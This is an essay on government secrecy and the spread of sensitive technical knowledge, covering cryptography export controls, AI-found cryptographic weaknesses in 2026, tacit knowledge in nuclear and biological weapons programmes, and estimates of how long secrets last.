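In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society IEEE in a letter that cryptographers who presented papers at international meetings might be breaking the export rules for weapons. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented two papers himself that October instead of letting his students take the risk. The letter also led MIT to wait a few months, until the end of the year, before sending out the RSA paper, which thousands of readers of *Scientific American* had requested. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing would be unconstitutional.

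The government had firmer authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, and violators face up to two years in prison. In April 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order in about two months. It withdrew Nicolai's in October, also after publicity. The orders could have done little to contain the wider field, because academics could publish their methods without applying for patents, and the RSA paper was already in circulation.

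Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. A study group that included academics and an NSA representative considered a compulsory scheme but recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the agency had no power over those who ignored its advice.

Xerox had government contracts, which gave it more reason to comply. In 1989 the NSA asked the company not to release a paper in which Merkle, by then an employee, described two new ciphers, and Xerox agreed. Someone who had received the paper for review gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group. A conference published the work the following year. This system of review resembled the one Gregory Breit set up for fission papers in 1940, but the war helped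 Breit win cooperation.

Export control had more effect. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition, and in the 1990s companies could usually get quick approval to sell it abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to find the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

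The rules delayed the arrival of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they did not stop foreigners from learning how it worked, because they could read the papers. American companies had to make a weak version for export, and some sold only that version because maintaining two was a nuisance. The government relaxed the rules mainly for commercial reasons. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, so the rules were costing American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most commercial encryption after a technical review. Some web servers still supported the weak settings in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

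Two individuals also made the export rules hard to enforce. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP, a program that let anyone encrypt email with public keys. He gave it away in June 1991, and copies were soon on computers abroad. Federal prosecutors began investigating him after the software had spread. The investigation frightened other programmers, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996, after nearly three years, without charging him. MIT Press printed the program's code in 1995 as a book, which the export rules did not restrict. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

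Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules before that panel reached a decision, and the case ended in 2003. As in the *Progressive* case, the higher courts never settled how far the government could restrict publication.

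### Two discoveries in late 2026

The NSA spent decades trying to get researchers to consult it before they published. In 2026, two AI companies said they had done so.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said they had consulted closely with officials about what to disclose and when, and mentioned no order to keep quiet. They named no affected system and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, an ordinary software patch can't remove them, and users will have to switch to a different cryptographic method.

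The companies recommended post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Researchers have known since the mid-1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, but nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency NIST published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, and the companies say the withheld findings don't affect those standards.

Anthropic's other discovery does concern them. On 30 November it published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about distances in such grids seem hard even for a quantum computer, so designers base ciphers on them. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys smaller but may help an attacker. In the most important paper, Anthropic described a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind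 these standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

A method that is faster in theory can be useless in practice if its advantage appears only for very large problems. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/10) steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes *n*^20. For a key of size 1,000, the old attack needs about 10^30 steps and the new one 10^60. The new attack is faster only for keys larger than about 2,200. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's result is similar. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, using it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

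About twenty outside cryptographers, calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, checked the lattice work. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes part of their statement. They found that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards and advised users to continue moving to them, because breaking the older systems would take a much smaller quantum computer. They also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. No outside group has published a comparable review of the withheld findings, so the public must rely on the two companies and the government for how serious they are.

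### How the rumours mixed them up

The lattice paper became known in stages. On 15 November, the night before a workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee who had declined to attend posted the 283-page draft to the group's chat channel and asked members to share it only with close collaborators. The cryptographers stayed up reading it. News then began to spread that Anthropic had a major result, but the paper did not circulate with it, so people who heard the news had to guess what the result was.

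Many of them guessed RSA. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog on 24 or 25 November that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a fast way to factor large numbers. According to *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, in Tom's Hardware, he did not know how much weight to give the rumours but was "virtually certain" that the companies had some important cryptographic results. He later crossed the comment out. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that on 26 November the journal *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough. Two days later an app developer repeated a rumour that one company had "cracked" RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the size that much of the internet uses. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

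Small actions by insiders then looked like confirmation. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's nearly empty website. Hours later, a workshop organizer changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said Anthropic's paper had been described to him, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text that lets someone prove later that they knew the text. Nobody can reverse a good hash, but anyone can test guesses against it, and by the next morning somebody had recovered the title.

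The title referred to lattices, and nothing in the paper concerned RSA. There was already some public evidence that RSA was still secure. In September an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and it produced no faster method. By the standard formula for the best publicly known factoring algorithm, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work.

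On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Many readers assumed the NSA meant the lattice papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited Anthropic's research as an example of the advances that prompted the warning. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, more carefully described the connection as unclear, pointing out that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left its advice on lattice standards unchanged. The companies settled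 the question on 5 December by saying that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The rumours were therefore wrong about RSA, so far as anyone has shown publicly, but right that the companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. It is unclear whether any of the rumours came from someone who knew about the withheld findings. James Lyne, who runs the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CNN he suspected that the rumours had combined two separate discoveries.

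Because of the confusion, companies spent a weekend preparing for a break in RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged during the week while cybersecurity shares soared. Critics blamed Anthropic for keeping a harmless paper quiet for weeks and then letting the rumours spread. Some suspected it of enjoying the attention. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* notes that the company's shares rose 15.5 percent on the day it published the papers, but that rise does not show why Anthropic stayed silent.

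Another possible explanation is that a truthful denial would have been hard to write. The companies had found the withheld weaknesses "in recent months", so they probably already knew of them when the rumours spread. Anthropic could have said that it had not broken RSA, if that was true, but reporters would have asked about each of the other systems. Once a company denies some rumours, its silence about the rest becomes informative. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli claimed as a prank that somebody had proved ordinary computers could match quantum ones, which would threaten much of today's encryption. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it, but by then neither company had answered reporters who asked whether elliptic-curve cryptography was at risk.

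### What outsiders worked out from the warning

Elliptic-curve cryptography, another kind of public-key system, replaces the multiplication of primes with arithmetic on the points of a curve, which gives similar protection with much shorter keys. Cryptographers who studied the NSA's announcement soon suspected one widely used curve, P-256. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* names Alfred Menezes of the University of Waterloo and Filippo Valsorda, who runs an open-source software company, among those who pointed to it.

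The NSA had told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. It had also suggested that RSA with 3,072-bit keys might serve as a stopgap. By the usual estimates, 3,072-bit RSA is about as strong as the elliptic-curve method P-256, so if the NSA tolerates RSA but wants P-256 removed, it may know something about elliptic curves that the public doesn't. But it may also have been repeating an old policy, because in 2015 it dropped P-256 from its recommendations and kept 3,072-bit RSA. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened any of the methods on its list.

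Google and Mozilla acted on the suspicion anyway. Google said that from 15 March its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates, the signed files that prove a website is genuine, use P-256. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Mozilla also began moving away from the curve but said it had no inside information, so its decision is not evidence that P-256 is weak, though many people will probably read it that way.

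As of 5 December 2026, outsiders knew that two companies had separately used AI models to find weaknesses, that the weaknesses were mathematical, and that they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had a plausible but unconfirmed guess about which system was involved. The method was not public, and nobody had reported that it had leaked. Physicists knew roughly this much about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, while its design was still secret. But a rival would not need uranium to repeat the cryptographic work, only a capable AI model and some good mathematicians.

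This may explain why the companies withheld the dates of their discoveries as well as their methods. A rival that knew a discovery's date could work out roughly which models had made it and judge whether its own models were good enough to attempt the same.

### How long the method has to stay secret

The companies said they test their models on cryptography because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. The day before, Goldwasser (2026) had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, an essay arguing for careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess it and respond. She opposed slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have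 tried openly to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, but other cryptographers have long made the same case for openness.

Her argument supports what the companies have done so far, but it gives them little reason to withhold the methods for long if rivals will make the same discoveries anyway. The two companies seem to have found their weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory with similar models could find them soon. But the companies may have found different weaknesses, and other laboratories may not yet have models as good.

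The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for judging whether there is enough time to replace old encryption before it can be broken. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay private, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an adversary can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will be exposed, because an adversary can record them now and decrypt them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Suppose medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs four years to change its systems. Records it sends under the old encryption at the end of those four years must stay private until year 14, so an attack that becomes available in year six exposes them. An attacker usually has to forge signatures on websites and software while people still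 rely on them, so for signatures it is mostly enough that *y* is less than *z*.

Withholding the method can only increase *z*, while the NSA's warning was meant to reduce *y*. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems, but now say they will finish in the first half of 2027. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, government agencies have until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption, to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest. If the withheld method stayed secret for as long as Cocks's version of RSA did, counting from the end of 2026, a rival would have it in the spring of 2030.

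The review group had asked for more openness than the companies have offered. In its statement of 30 November, before the NSA's warning, it urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a list would greatly help designers choose replacements. But a rival could also use a full list of the surviving systems to work out which others had been broken.

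## Why a leaked design is often not enough

A stolen weapon design is much harder to use than a stolen method for breaking codes. Soviet scientists had Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but they needed four years to build a copy. They had to produce the plutonium and learn skills they could not get from documents.

### What bomb designers could not write down

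MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known case for the importance of those skills in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore and compared the designers' accounts with the history of national bomb programmes. A later version appears as a chapter by MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*.

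The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected the design work to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned Edward Teller not to join, because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, including parts the physicists had assumed they could buy from the Army or Navy.

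By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs captured at most 95 percent of the physics, and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction within 25 percent of a test explosion's actual force "pretty good". They therefore had to judge when to believe a program, which they had learned to do by comparing its predictions with real tests. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook and gave up. A newcomer with a relevant background took about five years to become useful, and the country had only about 50 to 70 fully experienced designers.

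Factories depended on judgment too. When a part arrived with a nick or scratch, somebody had to decide whether the damage mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Engineers tried several instruments for one step in cleaning metal surfaces and found none as good as the human eye.

The designers had a reason to stress their own judgment, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim that only tests could train designers helped their side. MacKenzie admits this, but points out that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A harder objection to answer is that these designers had spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads, in which small errors can ruin performance. Such errors matter less in a large, crude bomb.

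### Copies that took longer than the original

Britain had the best chance of copying the atomic bomb quickly. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped compile a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he had memorized so much for the Soviet Union. In 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. Building the bomb took Britain five years, longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The British knew what each component should be like but often not how to make it, and they ended up changing the design.

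American officials said that China had given Pakistan the design of a warhead that had already worked in a test, yet the Pakistanis needed several years to master part of it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed to build a nuclear weapon, including specialized furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies. After about fifteen years, it still had no finished design and too little fuel for a bomb. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its most promising source of plutonium, but MacKenzie also cites an assessment that called a lack of skilled people the programme's "Achilles heel".

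Some of the record, however, suggests that a determined state can rebuild the missing skill. The first test by every country after the United States seems to have worked, although most of them had little personal contact with anyone who had built a bomb. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. One of the bombs left its test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are weak evidence about copying an existing design.

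As with the Soviet bomb, fuel production may have determined how long these programmes took, so their length is poor evidence of how much skill they needed. MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the fuel had been ready. Tacit knowledge may also matter less once a country has its first bomb. Four countries followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, and three of them made the step faster than the Americans had.

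### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

If making nuclear weapons depends on skill, the ability to make them can disappear with the people who have that skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in an important but limited sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to repeat much of the original work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists this loss of skill among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

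The United States has lost a small piece of its weapons knowledge in this way. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on Navy submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 it decided to make more to refurbish old warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. By then, the responsible agency had "lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", according to a GAO passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. The agency had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

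In March 2007 engineers had a process for making Fogbank that seemed to work, but the material showed problems in its final tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the agency made Fogbank an emergency priority that September and needed about another year to find a workable method. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) put the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million.

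In its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, Los Alamos partly blamed the loss of an essential impurity. One of the original ingredients had contained it, but the modern process removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they thought they were doing would not have solved this problem. A foreign spy who had stolen the complete instructions could have failed in the same way.

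Poor management made the delay worse. The agency had identified Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks and planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. GAO found that the agency opened the new plant about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as planned and put off work on the substitute until late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained people. The agency said in an official reply, which the Center also published, that its difficulties were normal for a new production line and that its new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

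The Fogbank case therefore supports a modest version of the argument. A country can forget how to make a material within about twenty years, but it can recover the skill if it still has laboratories, money and some old records. The weapons laboratories now try to prevent such losses. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapons knowledge to staff and a research centre that preserves it.

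### Materials and industry

Even a team with all the necessary skill needs materials, facilities and other resources that a leaked design does not supply. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country would need to join the nuclear powers. The list, which he calls incomplete, includes bomb fuel, processing plants, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

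In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that nuclear secrets are "probably much lower value than our system believes them to be". A country has to combine the technical information with a huge industrial effort. In his view, whether states succeeded in getting the bomb has usually depended on politics, expense, treaties, allies and sabotage rather than on access to written information.

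Wellerstein accepts that secrecy may still add some cost and time, which diplomats could use, though he thinks this is hard to demonstrate. But his evidence comes mostly from states that tried to get nuclear weapons, so it would leave out any governments that never began because secrecy made the task look too uncertain.

Political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to conventional weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), which compares two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The American F-22, a fighter that is hard to detect on radar, entered service in 2005. China's equivalent, the J-20, followed in 2017 and at first relied on Russian engines, even though Chinese spies had been stealing American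 aircraft data for years. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal files on the F-22 and two other military aircraft.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. The F-4, an American fighter of the late 1950s, had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has about 1.7 million. More parts and code create more ways for a small mistake in one place to cause a failure elsewhere. If a copier gets each step of a process right 99 percent of the time, the chance of getting every step right is about 61 percent for a 50-step process and less than 1 percent for a 500-step process. Real engineers test and correct their work as they go, but each correction takes time and draws on experience that the original maker gained from its own failures. Much of that experience is spread across whole companies and their suppliers, so a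 spy cannot copy it from a server.

Since 2019, China has fitted the J-20 with Chinese engines, and in December 2024 people photographed two new types of tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. Stolen plans may have contributed to this progress. Gilli and Gilli's best-supported claim is that theft did not let China skip the slow work of building an aircraft industry. Now that China has built much of that industry, its engineers can presumably make better use of stolen plans than before.

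### Kemp's case that the barriers have already fallen

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser at the State Department, thinks much the same thing happened with uranium enrichment decades ago. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies.

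According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with so few people and resources that "many or most of today's developing countries" could arguably do the same. He wrote that limited access to technology had once held countries back, but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. The technology needed for a bomb had stayed the same while the engineering ability of ordinary states kept rising. MIT News reports that, according to his analysis, today's controls would not have prevented the historical cases.

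A passage from Kemp in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) describes the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp put the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

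Kemp's argument allows that centrifuges require tacit knowledge, as long as a small team can acquire enough of it by trial and error. If he is right, a thief like A. Q. Khan gives a country a quicker start on something it could have done anyway. Controls on exports and information would then achieve little, and governments should concentrate on why states want the bomb. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have run centrifuge plants for decades without building nuclear weapons, which fits his view that motives matter more than technical ability.

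He also undermines MacKenzie's hope that if a disarmed world had to make bomb fuel again, the effort might be large enough for intelligence agencies to notice before anyone finished. A plant the size of a cafeteria would be very hard to find.

Kemp's conclusion is probably too strong for the least capable states. He studied countries that had chosen to work on centrifuges, and a government is more likely to do that if it already has some good engineers. Libya and Iraq both struggled, despite all they bought abroad. A state that has enriched uranium must also still build a weapon. Controls that only delay a country may still be worth having. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic review, notes that the question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945 and says that one article is unlikely to settle it.

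Kemp and MacKenzie disagree about how hard the work is, but on either view a leaked document matters less than it seems. A capable state could eventually do the work without it, and a much weaker one would need far more than the document.

### Biology as a test of written knowledge

Someone who has only written instructions should find biology easier than nuclear weapons work. Microbes reproduce, so a small sample can become a large one, and no enrichment plant is needed. In 2011 the American government had to decide how dangerous a scientific paper about a microbe could be.

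Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Both journals held the papers back. The next month leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted a year.

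In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in late March and reversed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had several reasons to change its mind. The new drafts made the immediate danger look smaller, and health officials might use the findings to recognize threatening changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a workable way to send the full papers only to people who needed them. Fouchier had also described his result at a conference in September 2011, so removing the methods could no longer hide from outsiders that such a virus was possible.

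Much of the disagreement was about who could use the details. Experts in the best flu laboratories could probably have worked them out themselves, and untrained people could not have followed them, so the papers would make the most difference to people with good laboratory skills but no idea how to begin. Nobody knew how many of those people might want to cause harm, and the board's split vote on Fouchier's paper reflects that uncertainty.

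Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) suggests that fewer people could use a leaked design than was feared. She studied past weapons programmes, partly through interviews with scientists who had worked in them, and found that money, published papers and samples had not been enough. The programmes that struggled lacked people with experience of the particular task, and their managers often kept staff from sharing what they had learned. Even in the huge Soviet programme, a new site could not take over another site's work using written instructions alone. Experienced staff had to help, and the transfer still took years.

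The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a familiar example. It had educated recruits, plenty of money and access to the scientific literature, but when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it harmed nobody. It had used a strain meant for vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

Failures like these are weak evidence about what someone who already has the skill could do. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an experienced researcher at an Army laboratory, although some scientists and members of Congress doubted the evidence. If the FBI was right, one insider with years of practice and access to the material killed people with anthrax, which Aum's whole organization had failed to do. Outsiders may also need less skill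 as companies sell more laboratory work as a service. MacKenzie describes a similar change in bomb-making, where people can now buy machines for tasks once done by hand, though Iraq's experience shows that buyers still have to learn to use them.

Since the H5N1 dispute, American policy has concentrated on controlling experiments rather than papers. The government introduced reviews of risky research in 2012, stopped funding some virus experiments in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with more scrutiny. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, in countries such as China and Iran. He also told them to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline to write one. Controlling experiments has an advantage over censoring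 papers, because a laboratory that never does the work has no results to leak. But a funding ban does not bind foreign governments, and it gives Washington little control over privately funded research.

### When a leak is enough

In his interview with D'Agostino, Wellerstein exempted computer viruses from his argument because a virus's code is already the finished technology. A leak is enough when the leaked material works as it is, can be copied perfectly and needs no scarce input.

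| What leaks | Does it work as it stands? | Does it copy perfectly? | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that exploits a software flaw | Yes, until targets install a fix | Yes | None |
| Centrifuge drawings | No | Yes | Skilled engineers, precision parts and uranium |
| Plans for a combat aircraft | No | Yes | An advanced aircraft industry |
| A sample of a dangerous microbe | Only in skilled hands | Nearly, though it can mutate | Laboratory experience |
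| AI model weights | Yes, with ordinary software | Yes | Computing power |

EternalBlue, which WannaCry used to spread, met all three conditions on every computer that lacked Microsoft's fix. Peter Williams's exploits met them only until software makers changed their products.

Which input is scarce also depends on who receives the leak. Khan's centrifuge drawings were much more useful to Pakistan, which had the engineers to use them, than to Libya. If Kemp is right that engineering ability is rising, a country that can't use a set of drawings today may be able to in twenty years, without any further leak.

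## How long secrets last

If a rival can eventually learn to use a stolen design, the government that owns it needs to know how long the secret is likely to last. Nobody has good statistics on this, because they would require a list of every secret governments have held and the date each one got out, and a government often doesn't know when a spy has taken something. The evidence consists of expert judgement, a few scandals, surveys of companies and some well-documented cases.

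### What the experts guessed

Late in 1969 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technical matters, set up a task force on secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and Edward Teller was one of its nine members. The task force delivered its report the following July (Defense Science Board, 1970). The members thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was "more reasonable" to assume that others would learn it in as little as one year, through independent discovery, spying or other means.

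Later in the report they gave a slightly different answer. They guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised the Pentagon not to rely on secrecy for more than one year when the information was vital. They did not explain why vital information would stay secret for less time. Presumably rivals try hardest to get the most important information.

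The task force relied on experience and a few examples. Soviet spies had quickly learned about the wartime atomic bomb. Officials, newspapers and trade journals often disclosed classified information. Britain and China had both developed hydrogen bombs without long delay, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had spent heavily to keep the technology secret. This last example is weaker than the task force suggested. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb about five years after the United States, and China nearly fifteen years after. Some of that time was spent building factories and waiting for political decisions, but neither case suggests that the secret lasted only a year.

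The task force also wrote that no one had ever managed to keep a truly important discovery secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work. That is hard to check, because most people wouldn't know about a discovery that had stayed secret. Within a few years, IBM and the NSA had a method of attacking ciphers that they kept secret for 16 years.

The task force's members thought that secrets differ in how long they last and how much protection they deserve. They wanted most research and early development to be unclassified, because a competent group can usually rediscover such results if it tries. They saw more reason to protect detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, especially while a weapon was approaching production. Plans for hypothetical emergencies could stay secret much longer, since releasing them would not speed up anyone's research. The task force suggested that the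 classification of technical documents be set to expire after one to five years. Under the rules of the time, much Top Secret technical material took 12 years to become public. The members thought that shorter periods and more selective marking could reduce the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent.

Vannevar Bush had taken the opposite view in April 1948, 22 years before the task force reported. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a manual for classifiers, he told a meeting of newspaper editors that the argument that no secret lasts long "flies in the face of the facts". His evidence was the "pulse detection of submarines", which the United States had worked on for years and kept secret. Bush considered this very fortunate for the country in the Second World War. He was disagreeing with people like the military writer Hanson Baldwin,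 who had argued in 1946 that "no military secrets can long be kept".

Bush had one good example, and the task force had several of mixed quality. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because a wartime secret only has to last until the war ends, while the task force was considering an open-ended rivalry with a state that had good spies and scientists. The task force believed that any lead would be temporary unless the United States followed each advance with another.

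John Foster, the Pentagon research director who had asked for the task force's report, told a Senate hearing in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for the number of years to keep something classified. President Kennedy's order of 1961 had automatically declassified one group of documents after 12 years. President Carter's order of 1978 set a general limit of six years, with exceptions, and President Reagan's order of 1982 dropped the fixed limits. These periods show how long officials wanted to keep information classified, which may be much longer than it stayed secret. Quist notes that some nuclear data had been classified for more than 40 years, whereas some conventional weapons technology becomes obsolete in about five.

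### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the risk that a secret will leak. He wanted to show that if scientists had faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, somebody would soon have talked. His formula applies to any secret that a group must keep.

If each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The probability *P* that the secret comes out within *t* years is then

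*P* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

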